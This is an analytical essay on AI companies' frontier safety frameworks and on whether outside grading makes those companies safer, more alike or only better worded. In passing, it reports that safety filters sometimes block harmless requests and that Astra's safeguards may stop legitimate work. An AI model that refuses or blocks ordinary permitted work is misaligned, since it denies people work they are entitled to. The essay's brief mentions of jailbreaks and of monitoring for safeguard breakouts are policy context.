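# Does comparing AI companies' safety practices make them safer, more alike, or only better worded?

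## How AI companies' safety practices are published and compared

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. Most of these documents focus on help with biological weapons, on cyberattacks, and on AI systems that automate AI research. Companies began publishing them in 2023. Outside groups soon began to compare them, and some now give scores and grades.

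Peer benchmarking means judging a company's practices against those of comparable companies. People who do it mostly hope to make the companies safer. A poor grade is embarrassing, and when one company adopts a demanding safeguard, the others can see that it is feasible. But comparison could also lead companies to converge on whatever most of their peers do, or to adopt wording that earns good grades without changing their practices.

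### What a framework contains

The core of a framework is a conditional promise. The company names a level of ability that would make a model dangerous, called a capability threshold. It tests its models for that ability and states in advance which protections it will have in place if a model reaches the threshold. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), companies usually add a process for identifying risks, rules about who decides, and a commitment to pause if the protections are not ready.

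*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes the two threshold levels in OpenAI's framework. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it deploys a model that has one. A "Critical" capability opens a new route to severe harm "with no ready precedent", and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

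On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra, a model it had not yet released, met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra was the first OpenAI model to cross this upper threshold, so for three years nobody outside the company could see what crossing it would involve. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026), the threshold concerns a model's ability to find and exploit new security flaws and to plan and carry out a detailed, novel attack, both with little or no human involvement. OpenAI responded by making Astra less willing to help with harmful cyber requests, monitoring it for signs that it had broken through its safeguards, and restricting access. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that a broad release would follow soon but that only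 a limited group of testers would get the model's full capabilities.

An OpenAI vice president, Amelia Glaese, told reporters that these safeguards may "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. The wording of a threshold therefore matters commercially as well as for safety, because a vaguer threshold gives a company more room to decide that its model hasn't reached it. The company also writes the threshold, runs the tests, judges the result and can change the text. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework when Constantin's article appeared, two weeks before the Astra announcement.

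A pause commitment covers the case where a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy tied each level of capability to a set of required protections and included an explicit promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still worked this way. Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed the current threshold only after installing the next set of safeguards and retesting the model to confirm that it needed nothing stronger. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

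### How publication spread

METR introduced the idea of such a policy in 2023, and Anthropic was the first to publish one. Anthropic (2026) dates version 1.0 of its policy to 19 September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. Four more joined later. California and the European Union have since written the idea into law.

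By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the documents, names six that had not, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. Of the remaining two, IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. Stelling and colleagues note that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published. Any comparison of frameworks therefore leaves out the companies that have not published one, and there is no reason to think these companies resemble the rest.

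### Four comparisons

METR gives no marks. It sorts passages from the twelve frameworks under nine headings and prints them next to each other, so that a reader can see how Meta and Microsoft, say, each define a dangerous level of help with chemical weapons. The headings are:

- capability thresholds
- security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run)
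- safeguards on deployment
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- testing that brings out a model's full abilities
- the timing of tests
- accountability
- updates to the policy

A table shows which of the twelve documents contain each element. For instance, nine have capability thresholds. The table compares the text of the documents, and its standard is generous because METR's definitions of several elements require only that a company state an intention. A firm promise and a loose one therefore both count as present.

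At the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance (who decides and who checks). One criterion is whether the company states a risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, which it might express as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. The researchers score each criterion from 0%, if the document does not mention it, to 100%, and they give lower scores for discretionary language such as "we may consider" than for "we will". They then use weighted averages to calculate each company's total. Two researchers made the initial scores and two others reviewed them all.

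The total scores are low, with a median of 18% and a high of 34%, partly because Stelling and colleagues chose a standard that they call aspirational. The differences between companies are therefore more useful than the absolute numbers. Stelling and colleagues also calculate a peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision found at any peer on every criterion. If one company scored 75 and 10 on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 10 and 75, each would have a total of 42.5, but the peer ceiling would be 75. The peer ceiling for the real companies is 54%, 20 points above the highest score, because no company is best at everything.

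SaferAI rates companies only on the text of their safety frameworks. Its 2024 ratings had also drawn on other public documents, including research papers and the reports that companies issue with new models. The researchers dropped these because a framework is a standing commitment, while a report on one model records what a company did once, and because large companies publish more of everything. The narrower method is fairer between companies, but Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that it can score a company higher or lower than its actual practices deserve. The criteria also don't cover the quality of a process, so a company can earn marks for defining a threshold that it has set too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

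SaferAI discloses that it helped to write the framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. G42 came third of the twelve companies, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. This suggests that a company can get a respectable score by writing its framework to fit the criteria, though it may only mean that good advice produced a good document.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is much broader. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies, using evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered the evidence from company documents, press reports and benchmark results. It also sent the companies 35 questions on matters they seldom disclose, such as whistleblower protections and the internal use of new models. Five of the nine answered. Each expert gave letter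 grades in the domains that matched their expertise, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get an overall grade, so a domain with four indicators counts as much as one with ten.

The domains rest on quite different kinds of evidence:

| Domain | Indicators | What the experts mainly judge |
|---|---|---|
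| Risk Assessment | 6 | Conduct: tests that companies actually ran or allowed others to run |
| Current Harms | 9 | Mostly outcomes: results on safety benchmarks, safeguards, the record of incidents |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Text: the published framework |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Both: stated strategy, published research, internal monitoring |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Both: company structure, whistleblowing policy and track record |
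| Information Sharing | 10 | Disclosure, public pledges, lobbying |

This breadth lets the experts grade a company such as DeepSeek, which has no framework to read. It also makes the overall grade hard to interpret, because a company could raise it by testing its models more thoroughly, by publishing a better document or by returning the survey, which is itself one of the indicators. The grades for Risk Assessment and Current Harms are more useful than the overall grade for judging whether comparison changes conduct. But much of the evidence about testing comes from the companies, and the institute concedes that it cannot verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. For example, it cannot assess what a company spends on protecting its model weights.

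The Index is also not fully independent of SaferAI. For the Safety Frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, though its own panel did the grading. If the two agree about a framework, that is weaker confirmation than if they had chosen their indicators and gathered their evidence separately.

The oldest of the four comparisons is an index of companies' openness that began at Stanford in 2023. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that people use to build many different products.) Of the indicators, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its distribution and use. The researchers ask companies to report on their own practices.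 If a company declines, they search for the information themselves, as they did for six of the 13.

The index measures disclosure, which is a kind of behavior, but a company can be open about weak safeguards. One indicator, for example, gives a company a point for disclosing its risk thresholds, however strict or lax they are. Many of the other indicators, such as those on water use and payments for licensed data, have little to do with severe risk.

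Changes in method can also greatly affect the index's scores. In 2023 the researchers used only public information. In 2024 they let companies disclose new facts in reports written for the index, and the average rose from 37 to 58, largely for that reason. In 2025 they replaced many indicators and added new companies, and the average fell to about 40. Some of the drop was real, because certain companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, but readers can't tell how much from the three averages alone.

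Because these ratings use such different methods, they sometimes rank the companies differently without contradicting each other. SaferAI scores Meta one point above Google DeepMind because Meta's document has more explicit commitments on modeling risks and on monitoring after release. The Future of Life Institute's experts gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+.

### Telling the outcomes apart

Scores like these can be put to work on the question of what comparison does, provided one looks at more than the average. Let *T* be the score that a company's published text earns, and *P* the score that its practice would earn on the same criteria. Four quantities then matter:

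- the median of *T*, which is the score of the middle company
- the spread of *T*, here the highest score minus the lowest
- the best score, the highest *T*
- the gap between text and practice, *T* − *P*, averaged over the companies

If comparison leads to ratcheting, each improvement by one company becomes the minimum for the others, and standards rise without falling back. The median and best scores both rise, and practice improves with them. If companies instead drift towards a common middle, their scores move closer together, but the median hardly changes and the best score stalls or falls. If companies only copy each other's wording, the median and best scores rise, but the gap widens between what companies formally adopt and what they do. Sociologists call this kind of gap decoupling.

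In an invented example, five companies score 10, 15, 18, 25 and 34, and each initially does exactly what its document promises. In the first of three scenarios, the four lower-scoring companies close half the distance to the leader, which itself gains 4 points. In the second, every company closes half the distance to the mean of 20.4. In the third, the published scores rise exactly as in the first, but practice doesn't change.

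| | Published scores | Median | Spread | Best score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 15, 18, 25, 34 | 18 | 24 | 34 | 0 |
| Catching up with the leader | 22, 24.5, 26, 29.5, 38 | 26 | 16 | 38 | 0 |
| Meeting in the middle | 15.2, 17.7, 19.2, 22.7, 27.2 | 19.2 | 12 | 27.2 | 0 |
| Better wording only | 22, 24.5, 26, 29.5, 38 | 26 | 16 | 38 | 7.6 |

The spread of the published scores shrinks in all three worlds, and this convergence is greatest in the world where the leader gets worse. So the finding that AI companies' frameworks have grown more alike would fit any of the three.

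A rising median does not settle the question either. The median rises slightly, from 18 to 19.2, even when all the companies simply move towards the mean, because one high scorer had pulled the mean above the median. The best score shows that the companies are converging in this way, because it falls from 34 to 27.2.

Published scores can't distinguish real catching up from better wording, because the two rows differ only in the last column. The company that started at 10 now has a document worth 22 and practice worth 10, a gap of 12, while the leader's gap is only 4. If wording is improving faster than practice, it makes sense to look first at the companies whose documents have improved fastest.

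With real data, the set of companies has to stay the same. If the weakest of the five drops out, the median rises from 18 to 21.5 and the spread falls to 19, although no company has changed anything. The criteria also have to stay the same. SaferAI says it will hold its method fixed for this reason, and the Future of Life Institute keeps its indicators largely stable, but the Transparency Index has changed both its indicators and its companies.

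The gap is by far the hardest of the four quantities to measure. SaferAI provides a fair estimate of *T*, but none of the four comparisons estimates *P* on the same criteria. The AI Safety Index domains that come closest to measuring conduct cover other matters and depend heavily on what companies report. Evidence about the gap therefore has to come mostly from single cases in which a framework required something definite and outsiders could see what the company did. Astra is one such case, though an imperfect one, because OpenAI itself decided that the model had crossed the line.

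## The view that comparison pushes companies to improve

Anthropic has argued since 2023 that AI companies can compete on safety as well as on products. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), the company's chief executive called for a "race to the top" in which companies and countries would build on each other's frameworks. Governments could then turn the best elements of each into rules.

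Anthropic had hoped that its policy would encourage other developers to strengthen their safeguards, and that such policies would become industry standards or shape laws. In February 2026 it concluded that this part of the plan had worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some governments, now including New York's, have started to require them by law. Amodei went further in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, saying that the other companies "all followed suit", though he added that Anthropic sometimes follows them. "All" is an exaggeration, since several companies still had no framework at the end of 2025. The order of events is also weak evidence of influence, because METR was promoting the same idea and the others might have published anyway.

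The graders have similar hopes. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed marking frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, partly to promote a race to the top. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, has used the same phrase about the institute's index. He told IEEE Spectrum that its purpose was "not to shame anybody" (*Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*, 2024).

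### How a comparison could change a company

Comparison can push a company to improve by influencing the people it depends on. Suppose a grader gives one company a C+ and its rival an F. A researcher with offers from both may prefer the first company, a business customer may worry about liability, and a regulator may look harder at the rival. The rival then has a reason to improve before the next grades come out. Stelling and colleagues write that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Their support for this is thin, because none of the works they cite is about AI companies. The works are about corporate social responsibility and the shaming of corporate offenders, except for a study of contraceptive knowledge among Nigerian adolescents, which must be a citation error.

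Customers put pressure on AI companies when they notice a fault. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a chief executive promising fixes on a Sunday after users complained about a model. Once one company finds a fix, its competitors have to find one quickly too. But customers rarely notice a missing safeguard against severe risks, and they may dislike the safeguard itself. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who helped METR develop the idea of such policies and later led Anthropic's 2026 revision, describes the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. The filters sometimes block harmless requests, so customers push for less filtering, and the company has to deal with their complaints and decide which customers to exempt.

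Fear of embarrassment can also motivate people inside a company. Karnofsky originally hoped that a company would try hard to meet a standard it had publicly linked to safety, even if nothing forced it to comply. He thinks this happened at Anthropic. Building filters that withstand jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) requires work from many departments with other priorities. Everyone knew that the goal was public and that the leadership supported it, so anyone whose decisions endangered it met resistance. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would otherwise have been easier to jailbreak in this area. He saw the work closely, but he also helped design the policy, and he is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

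There is less evidence that companies are embarrassed by a low rank than by missing their own targets. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies took part in the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time in December 2025. This suggests that they care about the index at least a little, though answering a survey takes little effort. In the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh. Some company must always rank last, so changes like these can't show whether companies are responding to the ranking.

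The argument from feasibility is stronger. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one company commits to a measure, such as hiring outside auditors, its competitors can no longer easily claim that the measure is impractical or premature, so they have to adopt it or find another reason not to. Anthropic's filters are a good example because the company built them. It activated them in May 2025 as part of stricter safeguards, judged the cost reasonable, and reports that some other companies have since introduced similar filters.

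A written commitment proves much less. On 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading in AI capabilities. One explanation they offer is that such companies face less pressure to carry out what they write, so ambitious promises are easy to make. Companies also can't set an example with a safeguard that isn't yet feasible. Anthropic quotes a report by the research organization RAND that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

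Finally, a published framework saves the next company work. Amodei says that for three months he spent 10–20% of his time on Anthropic's first policy, and that a co-founder spent half of theirs. Together, two of the company's most senior people put in about two months of full-time work. A competitor can read the result in an afternoon. Graders also suggest improvements. Stelling and colleagues give suggestions for each of the 780 pairings of a company with a criterion, and the Future of Life Institute lists ways for each company to raise its score "with relatively modest effort". This help mostly saves a competitor work on the text and the design. The competitor still has to build the filters, run them on every request and deal with the complaints.

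### Yardstick competition

Economists have a model in which comparison reliably makes firms improve. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, began with a regulated monopoly. If a regulator sets the price to cover the firm's own costs, the firm gains nothing by cutting them. Shleifer proposed making the price depend on the costs of identical firms instead. In a simple version, the price *p* that firm *i* receives is the average cost of the other firms:

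*pᵢ* = (sum of the other firms' costs) ÷ (*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of firms. The firm's profit on each unit is *pᵢ* − *cᵢ*, where *cᵢ* is its own cost. Because its own cost does not affect its price, the firm keeps every dollar it saves.

Imagine three hospitals that perform the same operation, and suppose that hospital C cuts its cost from $110 to $100:

| Hospital | Cost before | Price before | Profit before | Cost after | Price after | Profit after |
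|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 105 | 15 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| C | 110 | 95 | −15 | 100 | 95 | −5 |

C keeps the whole $10 it saved. A and B each lose $5 although they have changed nothing, and B now has to cut costs to break even again. Shleifer showed that in equilibrium each firm cuts costs to the socially efficient level. He noted that Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people, paid hospitals in much the same way.

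To apply this to safety, replace the price with a reward:

reward for company *i* = *b* × (*sᵢ* − average *s* of the other companies)

Here *s* is a safety score and *b* is the money a company gains for each point. A company would then pay up to *b* for one more point of safety. But no regulator pays AI companies this reward, so *b* has to come from reputation. Nobody knows how large *b* is, and it could be negative where customers dislike a safeguard. Tegmark himself doesn't seem to think reputation is enough. He told the Los Angeles Times in December 2025 that the absence of regulation puts AI companies in "a race to the bottom", without incentives to prioritize safety.

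The small number of companies is another problem. If the three hospitals agree to keep their costs at $110, each receives a price of $110 and none has to make an effort. Such an agreement is much easier among three hospitals than among three hundred, and Amodei counted only three to five companies at the frontier until recently. Something similar could also happen among AI companies without any agreement. Several frameworks contain a clause that lets a company's safeguards or risk judgements depend on what its competitors do. Stelling and colleagues observe that if one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls as well.

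Shleifer's scheme can handle firms that differ, provided the regulator can observe the differences. A regulator can audit a hospital's costs, but graders of AI companies depend heavily on what the companies disclose, so a company may be able to raise *s* without becoming safer. An inefficient hospital also only wastes money, while one careless AI developer could release a model that causes a catastrophe, even if developers are safe on average. *Don't rely on a race to the top* calls this the "adoption problem", meaning that competition can push companies to be safer without getting every relevant developer to be safe enough.

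### The ratchet in executive pay

Peer comparison has probably helped drive up the pay of American chief executives. A company's board typically picks a group of comparable companies and sets its chief executive's pay by reference to what theirs earn. *Compensation Benchmarking, Leapfrogs, and the Surge in Executive Pay* (DiPrete, Eirich and Pittinsky, 2010) collects several earlier findings on this practice. In a sample of 100 large firms in 1997, 96 said they used peer groups, and 73% aimed for the middle of the group. An older survey found 65% of firms aiming for the median and 35% for the 75th percentile. Another study found that 46% to 66% of firms in an index of 100 very large companies aimed above the median.

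It seems obvious that pay must keep rising if nobody wants to be below the median, but that doesn't quite follow. DiPrete and colleagues imagine that peer groups never change and every board aims for the 55th percentile. Low-paid executives get a raise to that level, and then the comparison gives no further push. For the ratchet to keep turning, a few executives have to "leapfrog" from lower down to the top of the range. The effect appears even if the other boards aim only for the median, as in this invented case with five firms:

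| Step | Pay at the five firms ($ million) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| Low payers move up to the median | 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| One firm leaps from 3 to 6 | 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 |
| Low payers move up again | 4, 4, 4, 5, 6 | 4 |
| One firm leaps from 4 to 7 | 4, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 |
| Low payers move up again | 5, 5, 5, 6, 7 | 5 |

Two leaps have raised the median from 3 to 5. So a ratchet continues only if somebody keeps aiming above the median, but not everybody has to. It also matters who leaps, because the median would have stayed at 3 if the best-paid executive had gone from 5 to 8 at the start.

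DiPrete and colleagues looked for this pattern in data from 1992 onward on the five highest-paid executives at large, medium and small companies in three stock indices. They found that a small and changing group of chief executives did leapfrog, even after allowing for performance and job moves. They then simulated how much these leaps had raised everyone else's pay, using a counterfactual, and concluded that the leaps could explain "a considerable fraction" of the overall rise in executive pay. The size of the effect is disputed. Some economists argue that pay rose because companies grew and a talented executive is worth more to a larger company. One study attributed the entire increase since 1992 to company size, but a replication with a revised sample attributed only half of it to size.

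The case shows that peer comparison can push a whole industry in one direction for years, but not necessarily toward higher quality, since the leaps went beyond what performance could explain. An AI ranking could similarly produce longer frameworks or more elaborate reports.

The incentives also differ. Executives benefit from higher pay and can influence the choice of peers. DiPrete (2019) points out that a board can aim for the median and still overpay by leaving out peers with low-paid executives. If the natural peers pay 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, dropping the lowest two raises the median from 3 to 4. An AI company bears the cost of its own safeguards, so it is tempted to compare itself with lax peers. This is a good reason to let outside graders choose which companies to compare.

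Further progress by the leading AI company puts a lot of pressure on the others if they want to be first, but little if most of them only want to look respectable among their peers. In that case, a leap by a company in the middle would do more. Anthropic's stated commitment is closer to wanting to be first. According to GovAI, Anthropic's 2026 policy commits it to matching a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and it can adopt them at similar cost. This written commitment can raise Anthropic's safeguards, though the cost condition gives the company considerable discretion over when to act.

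Since 2006, American regulators have required companies to name the peers they use in setting pay. In a University of Chicago release (2010), DiPrete called it an important open question whether this disclosure would slow the upward ratchet in pay. Jochem, Ormazabal and Rajamani (2021) later found that differences in chief executives' pay had shrunk sharply, including among companies of similar size in the same industry. One explanation that fits their evidence is that companies increasingly name each other as peers, and the researchers count mandatory disclosure among the causes. Disclosure may therefore have made pay more uniform, whether or not it slowed the increase.

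### The fear that a promise will become binding

The main objection to the race to the top is that it may discourage ambitious promises. A company that expects others to hold it to a voluntary commitment has a reason to commit to less. Karnofsky makes this point about his own work on Anthropic's first policy, which he saw as a draft to improve with experience. He was frustrated when people treated any loosening as dishonorable, and says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" design had he expected this.

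Suppose a company gains 3 units of reputation by making a promise, but would lose the equivalent of 10 by keeping it if the public or a regulator insisted. The promise is worth making only if the company thinks the chance of being held to it is below 30%. Anything that makes promises harder to withdraw raises this chance, so the promises companies still make are more credible, but they make fewer of them.

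The law can have this effect as well. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The sum is small for companies that spend billions on research, but a company still exposes itself to more fines by promising more, and risks very little if its framework is vague. Karnofsky had also hoped that voluntary practices would become a "floor" for regulation, which could discourage companies that oppose regulation from adopting them.

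Binding promises may distort testing. While Anthropic's pause commitment was in force, Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models fell short of the higher thresholds, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. His account is the best evidence for the objection, but he led the effort to loosen the policy. Anthropic did publish an ambitious policy in 2023, and that policy always allowed for revision.

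In reply to the objection, Karnofsky argues that companies should compete on what they visibly do and worry less about the text of their policies. He used to expect companies to compete to write better policies, which would then improve their conduct. He now expects committed employees at some companies to do good work, and other companies to match the parts that outsiders can see. Anthropic's new policy requires it to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a roadmap of safety goals. The policy doesn't ensure that these documents will be good, but Karnofsky hopes that good ones will put pressure on competitors that publish their own.

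This reply removes part of the fear, because a company can show what it does today without promising to do it forever. But Karnofsky also observes that governments find it much easier to require a practice that companies already follow, so a company that wants to avoid regulation still has a reason not to demonstrate a costly safeguard at all. A company that already pays for the safeguard, however, might be glad if the law required competitors to adopt it too.

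The pressure also depends on what outsiders can see and, as Karnofsky acknowledges, on how worried people are about AI. In his account, employees who care about safety do the good work in the first place, and comparison only helps to spread it.

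## The view that comparison makes companies alike rather than better

Organizations that watch one another can grow more similar without getting better at what they do. The best-known explanation comes from *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), in which the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations in the same line of work look so much alike. They argued that organizations now copied each other's structures for reasons other than efficiency, whether or not the structures worked, a process they called isomorphism. Max Weber, whose image of the iron cage the title borrows, had thought that bureaucracy spread because it was efficient.

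Harrison (2024) retells one of their cases in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*. WNET, New York's public television station, faced deep cuts in government funding and brought in consultants. The station had many small, autonomous departments, and the consultants recommended a more top-down structure that would make it "seem modern". WNET ended up looking like other broadcasters, but that doesn't mean its programs improved.

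### Three sources of similarity

DiMaggio and Powell studied organizational fields. A field is all the organizations that make up a recognized area of activity, including competitors and their suppliers, customers and regulators. The field of AI development would therefore include the graders as well as the companies they grade.

Some similarity is coercive. It comes from organizations on which a company depends and from "cultural expectations in the society" (DiMaggio and Powell, quoted in Beckert 2010, *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*). WNET, for instance, had to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. Other similarity is mimetic, which means that an organization that can't tell what works copies one that seems to know. A third kind, which DiMaggio and Powell call normative, comes from the professions. People who trained together, belong to the same associations and move between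 employers bring the same ideas about what the problems are and how to solve them.

Powell (2023) summarizes the theory in a lecture also titled *The Iron Cage Revisited*. Where competition is fierce and strongly rewards performance, organizations in the same niche become similar. Elsewhere, they may still become similar if they belong to a well-structured field and face at least one of the three pressures.

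The theory could apply to AI companies' safety practices even if fierce competition keeps it from applying to their products. The companies compete to sell capable models, and customers rarely notice when safeguards against severe risks are weak, so competition does little to weed out the weak ones.

The 1983 article also offers hypotheses about which fields will become most alike. Four of them bear on AI companies:

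- The fewer alternative models organizations can see, the faster they become alike.
- The more uncertain the technology or the more ambiguous the goals, the faster they become alike.
- The more they deal with the state, the more alike they become.
- The more an organization's managers take part in trade and professional associations, the more it will resemble the others.

When thirteen more developers agreed in May 2024 to publish frameworks, they had prominent examples from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to work from, according to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). The technology is uncertain too. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) observes that companies appear to lack rigorous ways of evaluating even their own safeguards. Legislators and an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, add to the contact between companies.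 The hypotheses therefore predict that frameworks will quickly become similar, but not whether the common version will be good, since companies could copy a useless practice as fast as an excellent one.

### Why copying can suit one company and harm the field

A company has good reasons to copy others. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) points out that a newcomer that imitates a long-established organization benefits from the acceptance the older one has won and may avoid its mistakes. Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that adopting the accepted forms brings an organization legitimacy and resources and improves its chances of survival.

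Copying harms the field because every company then makes the same mistakes. Suppose that five companies have models with the same dangerous ability. The established company's tests have a 20% chance of missing it, and each of the four newcomers would have a 30% chance if it designed its own tests. Each newcomer therefore lowers its own chance of missing the ability by copying the established company's tests. But copying raises the chance that all five companies miss it to 20%, from about 0.16% (0.2 × 0.3⁴) if they all design their own tests and their errors are independent.

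This matters only if a company that finds the problem warns the others. If it does, one good test is enough for the whole field, and variety is very valuable. If it doesn't, each company depends on its own test. The expected number of companies that miss the ability is then 1.4 with separate tests and only 1 with copied ones, so copying is the better policy for the field as well.

OpenAI and Anthropic did share some findings in 2025. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes how each company ran its own internal evaluations on the other's models. An exchange like this is most useful when the two companies' tests differ. But this one covered only models that were already public, so it could not have kept a dangerous model from being released.

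The frameworks show signs of shared errors. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* reports that AI companies generally ignored the existing literature on risk management in their policies, which had several gaps in common, such as no defined risk tolerance and no systematic way to identify risks. At least one company looked to its peers instead, since Stelling and colleagues note that its framework acknowledges and links to other frameworks. But companies might also have left out a risk tolerance independently, because few would want to publish the number of deaths they consider acceptable.

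Comparing companies only with their peers can't reveal these gaps, whatever caused them. SaferAI could identify them because it took its criteria from older industries, and even the best practices among the AI companies rate low by those criteria.

In *The Responsible AI Cage*, Johnson worries more about what happens after a field settles on one approach. The field can keep refining that approach, but when it stops fitting the problem, nobody is doing anything different that would reveal the failure. This seems a particular danger for frontier safety frameworks because the models change so quickly. If every company tests for the same few abilities in the same way, they could all miss a new kind of dangerous behavior.

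### Common practice as a defense against blame

A company that does what everyone else does is harder to blame when something goes wrong. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that where no mature standard exists, industry practice becomes the baseline, and that an organization can follow all its safety procedures and still cause a disaster.

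Barkett and colleagues' main example is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had documented erosion in the seals of the rocket boosters for years, but each flight that returned safely made the next one easier to approve. By the last launch, the engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe. Barkett and colleagues think that each generation of AI models released without catastrophe likewise makes the next one easier to approve. Imitation would make this worse, because a company could also take comfort from its competitors' uneventful releases. The analogy is limited because Barkett and colleagues selected three thoroughly investigated disasters, which show how organizations drift into danger but not how often the drift ends in disaster.

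The defense may also fail in court. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that adopts a safeguard and later weakens it because a competitor has none can't easily call the resulting harm unforeseeable. They compare such a company to one of five asbestos mines that employed the same worker, when exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without working there, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. Williams and colleagues don't offer a full legal analysis, but their point gives companies a selfish reason not to lower their safeguards to match a rival's.

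### How an average can pull leaders down

Copying explains why a company might adopt its competitors' mistakes. A field experiment on household electricity suggests that knowing the average can also make the best performers worse. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, studied 290 households in San Marcos, California. They read the electricity meters, then left messages on people's doors giving the household's use, the neighborhood average and tips for saving energy. For a randomly chosen half of the households, they also drew a happy face on the message if the household had used less than average and a sad face if it had used more.

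The results after the first message, in kilowatt-hours per day, were:

| Household's earlier use | Message | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Average only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Below average | Average only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Above average | Average and sad face | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average | Average and happy face | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

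All the changes were statistically significant except the last. The thrifty households that saw only the average used more electricity afterwards, and were still using about 1 kWh a day more at the final reading, three weeks after the second message. Those that also got a happy face used about the same amount as before.

Among the households that saw only the average, the savings and the increases nearly cancelled out. Weighting the changes by the number of households gives a reduction of about 0.05 kWh per household per day. Among those that also saw the faces, the reduction was about 0.6 kWh, or 4%. Yet the gap between heavy and light users shrank by about 2 kWh in both groups, so households converged by about the same amount whether or not they saved energy overall.

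Every household in the experiment received the average, so the experiment can't show how much electricity use would have changed without it. Households that use unusually little in one fortnight tend to use more in the next anyway. This drift should have affected households with and without the message of approval equally, because the researchers assigned the messages at random. The experiment is therefore better evidence that approval keeps good performers from getting worse than that learning the average makes them worse.

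Schultz and colleagues also warn that the finding may not extend to every kind of behavior. Saving electricity is private, recurring and widely approved of, and it saves the household money. AI safeguards mostly cost the company money, so a company that learns it is doing more than its peers has a stronger reason to cut back than a thrifty household does. But a company that cuts back has to get its own staff to accept the decision, possibly in public, while a household can simply leave the air conditioning on.

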